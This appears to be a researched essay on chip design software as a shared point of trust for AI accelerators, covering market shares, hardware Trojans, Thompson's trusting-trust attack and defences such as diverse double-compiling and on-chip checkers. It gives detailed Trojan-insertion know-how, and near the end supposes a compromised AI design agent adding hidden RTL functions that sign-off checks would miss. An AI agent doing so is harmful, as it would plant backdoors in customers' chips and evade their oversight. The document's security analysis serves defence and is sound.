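# Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens chip design software as a shared point of trust for AI chips

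## How chip design software works and where trust enters

Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a description of a chip into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and checks the result. Its users are design houses, the companies that design chips, whether or not they also make them. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do not make their own chips but send finished layouts to a foundry, a manufacturer such as TSMC that produces chips for others. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the EDA market.

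Until the 1970s, engineers drew circuits on graph paper and technicians cut the patterns out of red film with knives (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). In 1987, Synopsys introduced Design Compiler, the first commercial program to translate a written description of a circuit into logic gates. Two smaller firms merged in 1988 to form Cadence, which became the leading supplier of layout tools. Siemens entered the market in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics for $4.5 billion.

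Automating the drawing of circuits made chips with billions of transistors possible. Engineers now describe what a circuit should do, and software produces the circuit. If the software produced something slightly different from what they described, the difference would stay in the design unless someone noticed it.

### A two-bit counter, from code to layout

YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries*, part of the manual for the open-source design tool Yosys, uses a small example, a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again. Twelve lines of the language Verilog describe the counter. On each tick of the clock, the count returns to zero if the reset signal is on. Otherwise, it goes up by one if the enable signal is on and stays the same if not.

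Those lines are register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which engineers write to describe a chip's behaviour, today usually in SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog. Some teams start one level higher, with a C-like program that a high-level synthesis tool translates into RTL. Design houses also buy much of their RTL. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the code in a modern system-on-chip is custom in-house work. Engineers simulate the RTL at length before they freeze it, and the tools then carry out the later design steps.

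Logic synthesis comes next. The RTL goes in, together with timing targets and a library of available gates, and a netlist comes out: a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The example's library holds just five cells: a buffer, an inverter, a NAND gate, a NOR gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit between clock ticks. None of them can add. Synthesis therefore has to rebuild "add one" from simpler logic, which for this counter amounts to two equations:

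```
next bit 0 = (not reset) and (bit 0 xor enable)
next bit 1 = (not reset) and (bit 1 xor (bit 0 and enable))
```

The tool then builds each "and" and "xor" from the cells available to it, which produces two flip-flops with a small cluster of gates in front of them. Many clusters satisfy the same equations, and a commercial tool such as Design Compiler, Fusion Compiler or Genus tries thousands of them to balance speed, area and power. Because there is no single correct netlist to compare the output with, design houses use Formality or Conformal to run equivalence checking, a mathematical proof that two versions of a design compute the same function.

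Place and route positions the gates on the die and draws the wires between them. It needs the netlist and the foundry's process design kit (PDK), the files of rules, models and cell data for one manufacturing process. IC Compiler II and Innovus do most of this work on advanced chips; Fusion Compiler combines it with synthesis. For the counter, the tool would set the gates in rows, run power rails past them, and build a clock line that reaches both flip-flops at nearly the same moment. Place-and-route tools also edit the netlist. They add buffers to strengthen weak signals, swap gates for larger or smaller ones, insert test circuitry, fill gaps with dummy cells and add spare cells for later repairs. Even a layout that nobody has tampered with therefore contains many cells that no engineer wrote into the RTL.

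Sign-off is the last round of checks before manufacture. PrimeTime or Tempus calculates whether every signal arrives in time across the expected range of voltages and temperatures. Calibre, IC Validator or Pegasus checks the shapes in the layout against the foundry's design rules. It also runs a layout versus schematic (LVS) check, which extracts a circuit from the layout and compares it with a reference netlist. The design house then exports the layout as a GDSII file, which lists the geometric shapes on every layer. For a real chip, the file is many gigabytes. The foundry makes its masks from this file. A mask set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, so a mistake found after the masks are made is expensive.

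| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | RTL, gate library, timing targets | Netlist | Design Compiler, Fusion Compiler (Synopsys); Genus (Cadence) |
| Equivalence checking | Two versions of the design | Proof or counterexample | Formality (Synopsys); Conformal (Cadence) |
| Place and route | Netlist, PDK, timing targets | Layout and edited netlist | IC Compiler II, Fusion Compiler (Synopsys); Innovus (Cadence) |
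| Timing sign-off | Netlist, wire and gate delays | Report of late or early signals | PrimeTime (Synopsys); Tempus (Cadence) |
| Layout sign-off | Layout, design rules, reference netlist | Report of violations | Calibre (Siemens); IC Validator (Synopsys); Pegasus (Cadence) |

All three vendors now also sell AI agents that carry out design work. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that these agents remain subordinate to the older tools. The programs in the table therefore still matter as much as before.

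### Why nobody can read the result

An engineer could check the counter's netlist by hand in a few minutes. The Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor for microcontrollers, has 23,260 combinational gates, according to *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019), a study of how malicious design tools could harm a chip. Just looking at each gate for one second would take six and a half hours. AMD's MI455X, an AI accelerator, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, and looking at them at the same pace would take about ten thousand years.

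A netlist is easier to look at than to understand, because a gate means nothing without its connections. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that industrial systems-on-chips have up to millions of nets (wires joining gates), with up to tens of millions of connections among them. The counter's library had five cells, while the library for TSMC's N2 process has tens of thousands. Wong and colleagues note that the layout must also obey thousands of design rules, set out in manuals of more than 1,000 pages. No reviewer can keep all of this in mind, so design houses use other software to check the design software's output.

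Inspecting the tools is no more practical than inspecting the chips. Customers receive commercial tools as compiled programs, without source code. Basu and colleagues measured Design Compiler at roughly 290 megabytes and IC Compiler at roughly 400. Anyone can inspect the source code of Yosys, but it runs to about 937,000 lines of C and C++, according to Debian's *counter.ys* page. *HeisenTrojans* (2023), a study of security holes in design tools, describes EDA programs as running to millions of lines and containing bugs like any other code of that size. A deliberate addition would be easy to hide in that much code.

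### Hardware Trojans

The most important addition here is one that ends up in the physical chip. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit, usually with a trigger that detects a rare condition and a payload that then does the damage.

Basu and colleagues give an example from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans for research. The Trojan targets a unit that encrypts data in 128-bit blocks with the standard cipher AES. Its trigger is four one-bit flags. Each flag turns on when the unit receives that flag's own particular input block, but only if the flags before it are already on. The unit encrypts correctly until all four flags are on, when the payload sends the lowest eight bits of the secret key out through an ordinary output.

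Random testing is very unlikely to find such a Trojan. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit blocks, so a simulator that had tried a billion random ones every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have set the first flag. A trigger can also depend on time. If the counter from the worked example were made much wider and wired to fire at its last value, it would do nothing through weeks of testing and then fire in the field. Automated searches can miss Trojans as well. Popryho and colleagues planted Trojan-like patterns in netlists of industrial size, and the machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them.

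Most early research on hardware Trojans focused on the foundry or on someone tampering with a netlist. Attacks through design tools are less studied, but *TPAD* (2015), a proposal for preventing and detecting Trojans, already assumed that synthesis tools, layout tools and the foundry could each insert one.

### Three tests for a common point of trust

A common point of trust is a larger worry than a malicious tool at one company. A supplier is a common point of trust if it meets three separate tests: many design houses rely on it, compromising it alone could alter their chips, and no check they run would reveal the change.

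1. Is the tool shared? Many design houses must use it, in versions similar enough for one corruption to serve against them all.
2. Can it alter the chip? The tool must write something that ends up in the layout, or change something that another tool relies on when it does.
3. Would every check miss the change? One check that reports the alteration before manufacture is enough to fail this test, provided that someone acts on the report.

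These questions are easy to confuse and need separate evidence. Market dominance shows only that many chip designers rely on the same tools. If a laboratory attack plants a Trojan through an altered tool, it shows that the tool can alter a chip, but not whether the change would go undetected, unless the researchers also ran the checks that a real design house would run.

Many firms use Design Compiler, and it writes the netlist, so it fairly clearly passes the first two tests. Whether a change would escape detection depends on how the customer checks the netlist. If the customer compares it with the RTL in Cadence's Conformal, extra logic should appear as a mismatch. Basu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier published attacks through synthesis tools, which they say a complete design flow would easily catch. If the customer uses Formality instead, Synopsys supplies both the program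 that writes the netlist and the one that checks it, and an attacker inside Synopsys could in principle corrupt both. Formality itself writes nothing into the chip, but it could pass a change made elsewhere.

Using a checking tool from a different supplier is not always enough either. If a high-level synthesis tool plants a Trojan while translating a C program into RTL, the equivalence check after logic synthesis will miss it, even if the checking tool is uncorrupted, because the check compares the netlist with the infected RTL and the two match. An independent check therefore has to differ from the tool it checks in its code, inputs and supplier.

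### Who could corrupt a tool

The vendor is the most obvious suspect but perhaps the least likely, because exposure would damage its business. Basu and colleagues point out that vendors could still have a motive, since EDA companies also sell ready-made circuit blocks, sometimes in competition with their own customers, and could profit from making a rival's design a little slower or less reliable. Basu and colleagues suggest that a vendor would degrade the design subtly because outright failure would attract attention.

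An insider at the vendor could tamper with a tool without the company deciding to do so. Basu and colleagues say that engineers who develop EDA tools routinely leave debugging functions in them that customers do not know about, so one more might not stand out. An intruder could break into the vendor's build system, the computers that turn source code into the finished program, and alter the official release while the source code showed no sign of tampering. A state could also compel a vendor under its jurisdiction to ship an altered tool, on grounds of national interest.

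In all four cases the change enters the software before it leaves the vendor, so it can reach every customer who installs that release. The fifth attacker instead replaces or modifies the copy installed at one design house. This requires access to that company's computers and normally affects only its chips. A malicious design file may be enough to gain that access. *HeisenTrojans* explores attacks in which such a file exploits a bug in the tool that opens it.

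The US National Security Agency (NSA) makes the same distinction in its guides to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) guide for assurance level 1, the lowest of three, lists the substitution of a modified design suite as a threat, but not the alteration of the suite while the vendor is developing it. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) guides for levels 2 and 3 both include that second threat, and level 3 covers attacks that need a nation-state's resources. The agency evidently considers corrupting a vendor harder. AI accelerators are mostly not FPGAs but application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose logic is fixed at manufacture. The NSA published a separate catalogue for ASICs in August 2026, and EDA software is one of its 18 categories of compromise, according to IC News' *NSA releases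 guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Attackers who can directly edit design scripts, netlists and foundry process data don't need a corrupt tool, and the new guidance also covers tampering with those files, as the chip company Rambus points out.

A compromised tool that reaches many customers may not harm many chips. A general-purpose tool processes whatever design it receives, so a Trojan built to leak keys needs a way to find them. Basu and colleagues describe two methods. The altered tool could scan each design for a recognisable pattern, such as the repeated rounds of AES, and act only when it finds one. Alternatively, an accomplice at the design house could switch on a hidden function that the vendor had shipped to everyone. Using an accomplice makes the attack more precise but limits it to one firm. Pattern-matching could work at many firms at once, though the altered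 tool would have to get past each firm's own mix of checking tools.

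## What market records show about the tools AI chip designers share

An altered design tool can harm only the chips of firms that use it. Market records give the best public picture of which firms use which tools, but most of them measure spending, which is a rough guide to how many chips each tool is used on.

*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Synopsys took in about $8 billion in 2025, Cadence $5.3 billion and Siemens EDA an estimated $2.2 to $2.5 billion, which together make up over 85% of an $18 billion industry. The market used to be less concentrated. In *Griffin Securities' Jay Vleeschhouwer Offers Wall Street View of EDA Industry* (Smith, 2022), the financial analyst Jay Vleeschhouwer said that the largest companies, of which he counted four, had gone from 75% of revenue to about 90%. Synopsys has since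 bought the fourth, Ansys, which makes software for simulating physical systems.

These totals include a lot besides chip design tools. According to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026), ready-made circuit blocks brought in 38% of the industry's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, more than any other category, and software for circuit boards and multi-chip modules brought in another 9%. The two categories that cover most tools for designing and checking chips made up 49%. A vendor could therefore earn a large share of the industry's revenue even if few customers used its synthesis tool, so market shares for individual tools are more useful.

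### Shares by tool

The estimates by Kundojjala and colleagues differ sharply from one step to the next.

| Step | Estimated share | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | Design Compiler (Synopsys) 84–85% | Writes the netlist |
| Place and route | Split between Synopsys and Cadence | Writes the layout and edits the netlist |
| Timing sign-off | PrimeTime (Synopsys) above 90% | Checks timing |
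| Layout sign-off | Calibre (Siemens) above 85% | Checks the layout |
| Simulation | VCS (Synopsys) 45–50%; Xcelium (Cadence) 40–45% | Runs the design in software |
| Emulation | Palladium (Cadence) 55–60%; ZeBu (Synopsys) 35–40% | Runs the design on special hardware |

Design Compiler stands out because it generates part of the chip's design for most of the market. PrimeTime and Calibre have market shares at least as high but, like Formality, they mainly check what other tools produce.

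Place-and-route tools also produce part of the chip's design, and their market is divided among vendors. Cadence's Innovus took 10 to 15 percentage points of market share from Synopsys between 2015 and 2020, until Synopsys launched Fusion Compiler and the shares settled. Two design houses that both use Design Compiler may therefore send its netlists to different vendors' layout tools. Market shares for the other tools have barely moved in a decade.

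None of these figures shows how many Design Compiler customers check its netlists with Cadence's Conformal and how many use Synopsys's own Formality. That split matters at least as much as these figures do in judging whether a change would go unnoticed.

### How many designs use the same combination

Suppose for a moment that the shares count designs. If 84% of designs use Design Compiler, 16% do not, and if 90% use PrimeTime, 10% do not. The overlap is smallest when no design belongs to both of those leftover groups. Even then, most designs use both tools, and the same reasoning extends to Calibre:

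```
Design Compiler and PrimeTime:  at least 84 + 90 − 100 = 74%
all three tools:                at least 74 + 85 − 100 = 59%
```

The share of design houses that use all three tools also cannot exceed 84%, the share that use the least common one. If design houses chose each tool independently, about 64% would use all three (0.84 × 0.90 × 0.85). The true figure is probably higher, because Synopsys sells Design Compiler and PrimeTime together, so a customer who has one is more likely to have the other.

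However, the shares are analysts' estimates and may count revenue, in which case the calculation no longer holds. If one customer paid $85 million for one tool and 15 customers paid $1 million each for its rival, the first tool would have 85% of the revenue but only one of the 16 customers. Tools for 3-nanometre processes cost three to five times as much as tools for 28-nanometre ones, so revenue shares give extra weight to firms that design advanced chips. That may make the figures more relevant to AI chips, but they still don't measure how many of those firms' designs went through a given program.

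### Claims of total share, and rivals' wins

In 2016 Synopsys told investors that every tape-out (the release of a finished design to the foundry) at 10 and 7 nanometres so far had used its tools. In 2019 it claimed "100% market share at 12nm and below". Yet Cadence said that all of the top 20 semiconductor companies were using its digital design software by the end of 2022, and it won 36 new customers for its complete digital flow in 2024.

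Both companies can be right, because a design house that lays out its chip in Cadence's Innovus and checks the timing in Synopsys's PrimeTime is a customer of both. Settling the matter would require knowing how many designs use only one vendor's tools. Synopsys gave part of the answer in 2023, when it said that roughly two-thirds of 3-nanometre designs relied exclusively on its flows. It also claimed that 95% of designs overall used its tools. If both percentages describe the same designs, about 28% combined Synopsys tools with a rival's and 5% used none from Synopsys.

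Even "exclusively" does not rule out the use of other vendors' tools. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all specify Siemens's Calibre for the final layout checks, so a design that met this requirement used at least one tool from outside Synopsys.

Vendors also sell to hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, which now design their own AI chips. Synopsys said in early 2025 that a US hyperscaler had taped out a 2-nanometre test chip using only Synopsys's flow. Cadence reported that a "marquee" hyperscaler had chosen Cadence's full digital flow for the first AI chip whose physical design the customer managed itself. Neither company named the customer in its announcement.

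Synopsys stopped publishing detailed counts of design starts after 2019. Kundojjala and colleagues think it did so because it feared antitrust trouble, and they take its steady revenue growth since then as a sign that it has kept its market share. That is plausible, but its revenue could also have grown while its share shrank, if the market grew faster.

### Which tools particular AI chip designers use

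The best evidence about a single company concerns Nvidia. In *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, Burke (2026), an analyst at the technology advisory firm Futurum, reports that Nvidia runs Synopsys's VCS and Cadence's Jasper on its own Vera processors. Burke adds that Nvidia engineers already apply a Cadence AI agent to the company's AI infrastructure. So Nvidia uses tools from at least two of the three vendors. But VCS and Jasper only check designs, Jasper by proving properties of them mathematically, so their use doesn't show which program writes the netlists of Nvidia's accelerators or network adapters.

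AMD is evaluating Synopsys agents for debugging its next generation of products, according to Burke. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) stresses established tools and strict verification but names no vendor. AMD probably had tools from both Synopsys and Cadence at one point. When AMD bought the chip company Xilinx in 2022, their licences overlapped, and the two vendors competed for the combined contract.

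There is less public evidence about the hyperscalers. Kundojjala and colleagues note that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each need a full set of design tools for their AI chips, but do not say which vendors' tools they use. Siemens' *Is Agentic IC Design the Next Big Thing?* (2025) describes a panel at a Siemens chip design event with speakers from Google and Nvidia, which shows contact between the companies but little more. A headline beneath Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys* announces a multi-year agreement between Synopsys and Amazon for custom silicon, but it covers circuit blocks first and engineering software only in general terms. Microsoft hosts Synopsys's Fusion Compiler on its Azure cloud, which shows what Microsoft offers to others but does not establish how it designs its own Maia accelerators.

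Broadcom and Marvell sell switch chips and also design custom AI chips for other companies. Broadcom's custom chip group alone spends an estimated $200 to $500 million a year on tools, circuit blocks and emulation hardware. Broadcom also works with Cadence on AI agents. Both firms hold tool licences on behalf of their hyperscaler clients and take several advanced chips to tape-out at once. An attacker who replaced the tools installed at one of them could therefore reach several companies' chips, which is much more than tampering with one design house normally achieves.

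For switch chips and network adapters, the evidence of shared tools comes from market-wide shares and company-wide spending. There is no evidence for individual products.

### What keeps customers on the same tools

Foundries strongly influence which tools chip designers use. They develop each process design kit jointly with the vendors, starting about two years before production, and tell customers which sign-off tools to use. ABI Research reports that in September 2025 TSMC worked with all three vendors to certify flows for its latest processes. A design house that prefers an uncertified tool would have to persuade the foundry as well as its own engineers. The requirement to use Calibre has a mixed effect on security, because it makes nearly everyone depend on the same program but also gives a firm that buys everything else from Synopsys one check from another supplier.

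The order of the design steps also discourages switching, because a team that changes its synthesis tool must rerun place and route and every sign-off check. Going from RTL to silicon takes 12 to 24 months at advanced processes. Correcting a chip after manufacture costs $50 to $100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months, so few managers would take that risk for a modest saving on software.

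Licensing reinforces this because the largest 50 to 100 customers sign multi-year agreements that bundle a vendor's tools, often including secondary ones at no extra charge. Finance departments see one annual payment and cannot tell what synthesis costs. Bundling can also discourage independent checks, because a customer whose bundle includes Synopsys's Formality would have to pay separately for Cadence's Conformal.

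Retraining adds to the cost of switching vendors. After a merger between a Synopsys customer and a Cadence customer, the losing vendor's contract typically continues for two or three years while engineers finish their projects and learn the other tools. Kundojjala and colleagues put annual retention at 95% or more for core tools and 99% or more for sign-off. Many apparent attempts to leave are bargaining. The customer announces an evaluation, the vendor offers a discount of 15 to 25%, and the evaluation ends.

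Vleeschhouwer told Smith that large markets such as synthesis and place and route are very hard for new firms to enter, while the easier niches are too small to support a company for long. Successful newcomers usually sell themselves to one of the large vendors. Starting from scratch has gone badly even for an incumbent. Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, was the largest vendor in the late 1980s when it decided to rewrite its whole software suite. The new version shipped in 1992, years late and full of bugs, and by then Cadence had overtaken Mentor.

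Customers can still combine tools from different vendors, which matters for the security checks discussed later. When Synopsys bought Ansys, Britain's competition authority, the CMA, considered whether the merged company might bundle its products or make them work less well with rivals' tools. It concluded that the company would lose more than it gained by doing so. That conclusion rests on commercial incentives, which would not restrain an intruder or a government.

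### How quickly a new version spreads

A corrupted release does no harm until a customer installs it. Kundojjala and colleagues write that customers "always run the latest version", because annual licences now include updates. Under the older permanent licences, customers could stop paying for maintenance and stay on an old version for years, and many did in downturns.

Even with a right to the latest version, design teams commonly freeze their tool versions once a project is under way, because a new release can change results that engineers have already checked. The need to rerun later steps is another reason to freeze versions, and also a reason to stay with one vendor.

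Freezing tool versions would limit how far a short-lived compromise spreads. Suppose projects last 18 months, start at an even rate, and keep the version that was newest when they started. If a vendor shipped a corrupted release and replaced it after three months, about one in six current projects would have it. If nobody noticed for 18 months, every current project would. Teams that update as soon as they can would all be exposed within weeks. But a team that froze the corrupted version and missed the vendor's warning might go on using it until tape-out.

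Real projects fall between these cases, since teams also install fixes for bugs that block their work. The market shares are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many firms one bad release could reach than to a forecast.

### How far Chinese tools replace the three

US export restrictions, including a brief halt to sales in 2025, have pushed Chinese design houses towards local software. Synopsys's revenue from China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year, and its managers told investors that customers it could no longer supply usually turned to local vendors. Cadence's sales in China, however, beat the company's own forecast in the same year.

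The Chinese vendors' gains have come mostly at mature processes. Empyrean, the best known of them, built its business on tools for analogue circuits and display panels, whereas an AI accelerator is mainly digital and needs a complete digital flow. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that no vendor outside the three, including Empyrean, has more than 5% of any core category. Chinese tools may already have replaced the three vendors' software for some older and simpler chips, but there is little sign yet that they have replaced the full flow for advanced accelerators.

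### AI agents and models inside the tools

The newest tools that design houses share are AI agents that operate the design software for them. Downing notes that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have built their agents largely on Nvidia's software. According to Burke, all three have adopted Nvidia's OpenShell, which controls what an agent may do. Companies that chose different design tools could therefore end up relying on Nvidia as a common supplier.

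Nvidia also became a part-owner of one vendor in December 2025, when it bought $2 billion of Synopsys stock at $414.79 a share (Synopsys, 2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Buys $2 Billion of Chip Software Maker Synopsys Stock* (2025) puts the stake at 2.6%, far too little to control the company, and the partnership that came with it is not exclusive. The engineering side of the deal may matter more, because Synopsys plans to use Nvidia's software libraries to speed up many of its programs, including those for chip design and layout checks. If AMD ran those accelerated versions, it would rely on its main competitor's code while designing rival chips. Basu and colleagues' concern about vendors that compete with their own customers would then apply to Nvidia too, although there is no sign that Nvidia has misused its position.

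Synopsys's verification agent starts from a specification, directs more specialised agents to plan and run tests, and debugs the failures. Cadence's ChipStack is also a group of agents, which Cadence managers described to SiliconANGLE (2026) as something like a junior engineer. Another Cadence agent, InnoStack, handles the steps from RTL to layout. Siemens's agents continually check their decisions against its conventional, physics-based programs. All of these agents still call the older tools, so they add to the existing dependence.

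Under an agreement announced on September 30, 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys are developing GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools directly. An engineer will set a goal, such as lower power use, and agents will run the tools, read the results, change the design and try again before the engineer reviews the outcome. The two companies will share the revenue, and some chip companies have begun early trials, according to Design & Reuse. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had already improved circuits in Jalapeño, its own AI accelerator.

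林 (2026) reports in *AI加速晶片開發* that Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the model's output must still pass sign-off in Synopsys's conventional tools. This is a sensible protection against a model's mistakes but a weaker one against a deliberate change, because the same vendor supplies the checks and because sign-off covers timing, power and layout, none of which would reveal an unwanted function in the RTL. If a compromised agent added such a function before synthesis, equivalence checking would miss it, just as it would miss a Trojan from a high-level synthesis tool. Catching the addition would depend on simulation, proofs about the RTL itself, or an engineer noticing the extra lines.

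Unlike the older tools, GPT-Synopsys will run on computers that OpenAI hosts. A design house can keep an installed copy of Design Compiler unchanged for a whole project. With a hosted model, the provider decides when the software changes, unless it lets customers keep a particular version. A corrupted update could then reach every customer on the same day, including teams that had frozen all their other tools.

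## What theory says about untrusted design tools

Customers cannot read the source code of commercial design tools, but reading it would not be enough to show that a tool is trustworthy. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a backdoor in a C compiler, which turns C source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson first made the compiler recognise the source code of the Unix login command and compile it so that it also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this change, so Thompson added code to recognise the compiler's own source.

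The C compiler is written in C, so the old version compiles each new one. When the corrupted compiler compiled a clean copy of its own source, it put both backdoors into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines, and the login command would stay corrupted "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that no amount of source-code review protects a user from untrusted code, and that any program that handles other programs could carry the attack.

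A synthesis tool is such a program, and it could alter its output when it recognizes a pattern in the design, as Thompson's compiler did. Reviewing the RTL would not reveal the change, because it would appear only in the tool's output.

The argument fits FPGA tools best. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2024) describes these tools as nearly black boxes, typically tens of gigabytes, with output in a proprietary format, and concludes that designers therefore have to trust them completely. EEJournal (2017) described an attack that switches on a Trojan only as the tool writes its final file, while the tool's internal copy of the design looks harmless. ASIC designers are better off because other companies' programs can read their netlists and GDSII files.

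The self-copying part of Thompson's attack fits chip tools less well. Design Compiler does not compile itself, so a backdoor in it could not copy itself into the next version the way Thompson's did. A corrupted software compiler at Synopsys could instead recognise the synthesis tool's source code and add the backdoor to every release. In principle, a corrupted design tool could also alter a processor on which engineers later run the same tool. That processor would have to recognise the tool from a stream of machine instructions, which is much harder than matching lines of source code. Self-copying would help an attacker only to hide the backdoor from the vendor's own engineers, because customers never see the source code.

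### Wheeler's reply and why it does not carry over

Thompson's attack long seemed impossible to counter. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, presents a way to detect it, which he set out in a 2005 paper and extended in a 2009 dissertation. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is one that normally compiles itself:

```
stage 1 = the suspect compiler's source, compiled by a second compiler
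stage 2 = the same source, compiled by stage 1
test:     is stage 2 bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler?
```

Stage 1 will normally differ from the suspect compiler, because two compilers turn the same source into different machine instructions. But if the suspect has no hidden backdoor, the two should produce the same output from the same input, since both come from the same source. If the suspect contains a backdoor that is not in the source, stage 2 will lack it and so differ from the suspect. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in the second compiler, which the defender can choose after the attack has taken place. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been corrupted on purpose.

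If a design house runs its RTL through both Design Compiler and Cadence's Genus, it gets two netlists that differ in many gates, even if neither tool is compromised. Both netlists correspond to Wheeler's stage 1. There is no stage 2, because the netlist of an AI accelerator is not a synthesis tool and cannot translate anything. Wheeler stresses that the method never assumes that two compilers produce identical output, and relies on the second round of compiling to remove the differences. Without that round, the design house needs a comparison that ignores differences in gates and reports only differences in function, such as equivalence checking.

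Wheeler's method can still check the tool itself, because the 2009 version also covers programs that do not compile themselves. Synopsys could rebuild its software compiler using a second compiler, use the result to rebuild Design Compiler, and compare that with the release it is about to ship. This would detect a change that an intruder made to the release in the build system, but not one that an insider added to the source code. Anyone could run the same test on Yosys, but only the vendor or someone it trusts with the source code could run it on a commercial tool.

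### Finding a standard circuit and waiting

Thompson's compiler looked for one well-known program. *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) argues that a design tool could look for well-known circuits in the same way. The tool could search the Verilog text for a pattern, look for unusual arrangements of wires, or use equivalence checking to test whether a small block computes a known function.

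A design tool can easily find cryptographic circuits because their standards are public. The older cipher DES uses at least six distinctive rearrangements of 32 bits, which in hardware are crossed wires between two registers. AES replaces 8-bit values according to a fixed table, so a tool can try all 256 inputs of a suspected block and compare the outputs with the table. Random-number generators contain recognisable constants. Roy and colleagues note that changing one digit of such a constant can make the sequence repeat ten times sooner, and setting all the digits to zero removes the randomness.

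The scripts that run the tools are just as useful to an attacker, who can alter them without access to the vendor. An altered script can insert a Trojan by editing the Verilog before synthesis or the netlist afterwards. Roy and colleagues think editing the Verilog is easier, because it mostly involves changing text, and the synthesis tool then blends the Trojan into the surrounding logic.

Roy and colleagues suggest a hidden counter to keep the Trojan inactive until testing is over. In a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, a 50-bit counter takes 13 days to reach its last value. A simulator running a thousand cycles per second would take more than 35,000 years. The Trojan can also require a secret input, so that it does not go off by accident. If the Trojan goes in before software generates the factory's test patterns, those patterns will test it for manufacturing defects like any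 other part of the chip.

These tricks work against tests that run the circuit from its starting state. The usual equivalence check instead allows the registers to hold any values, so it covers the case in which the hidden counter has already finished, and it reports that the netlist then behaves differently from the RTL. A 13-day delay therefore does not hide a Trojan in the netlist from this check. An edit to the Verilog could still get through, like a Trojan from high-level synthesis, unless the design house keeps its approved RTL on a separate machine and compares the netlist with that copy.

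### Checking results on the chip

Roy and colleagues base their own remedy on the idea that checking a result can be easier than computing it. The idea comes from a processor design in which a small module checks the main processor's results at full speed. They would put similar checkers on other chips, for example to test whether a random-number generator still produces random output, and shut the chip down if it does not. The checkers would be built with different tools from the rest of the chip. They admit that this may only slow a resourceful attacker.

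If one tool processes both a circuit and its checker, it can alter both so that the checker reports no error. *TPAD* deals with this by splitting the design. A trusted script writes the RTL for the checking circuits, and separate tool runs synthesise and lay out the two parts, so no run has the complete design. The runs would also need to be on separate computers, because a malicious tool could otherwise save data to the disk in one run and read it in another.

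*TPAD* found that splitting the design neither increased area nor reduced speed in the three circuits it compared. The checkers, however, increased the area of a specialised signal-processing engine by 7.4% and that of a general-purpose processor by 114 to 165%. An AI accelerator also does specialised arithmetic, so its increase might be closer to the lower figure, but *TPAD* did not test one.

*TPAD* also points out that a Trojan from a design tool will probably be in every chip, so destroying and examining a few should reveal it. But if the examiners compare those chips with the finished layout, the two will match, because the tool put the Trojan into the layout too.

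### Leaving the tool no room

On-chip checkers detect a Trojan after the chip is made. *Synthesis of trustable ICs using untrusted CAD tools* (Potkonjak, 2010) proposes keeping Trojans out of the design. The designer specifies the circuit so that the untrusted tool has no room to add anything. The tool then does the difficult synthesis work, and the designer checks the result with a very simple program they wrote themselves.

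A small change to the two-bit counter shows where a tool finds room. Suppose the counter runs 0, 1, 2 and starts again. Two bits can also hold the value 3, but the counter never reaches it, so the RTL may leave open what should happen next. Ignoring reset and enable, here are three possible circuits:

| What happens at 3 | Next bit 0 | Next bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to 2 | not (bit 0 or bit 1) | bit 0 |
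| Goes to 0 | not (bit 0 or bit 1) | bit 0 and not bit 1 |
| Stays at 3 | not (bit 0 xor bit 1) | bit 0 |

All three count correctly from 0 to 2. An honest tool would pick the circuit that goes from 3 to 2, because the next value of bit 1 is then just a wire from bit 0. If the designer requires 3 to lead to 0, the circuit needs extra logic. A malicious tool might choose the circuit that stays at 3, which would work normally until something such as a dip in the supply voltage pushed it to 3, and would then stop counting. An equivalence checker that accepts any behaviour in the unspecified case would pass all three.

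Real designs can have more dangerous gaps. Basu and colleagues describe a control circuit whose designer has not defined what happens when a particular input arrives in a particular state. A malicious tool could use that input as a trigger, without needing a voltage dip. Equivalence checking is sure to catch this only if the RTL defines every case.

Closing such gaps can require a lot of extra hardware. Basu and colleagues report that one published defence for incompletely defined control circuits adds around 90% more hardware, which they call unrealistic. That figure is for a different method from Potkonjak's, and the increase for a whole chip may be smaller. If the control circuits took up 2% of an accelerator and only they grew by 90%, the chip would grow by less than 2%.

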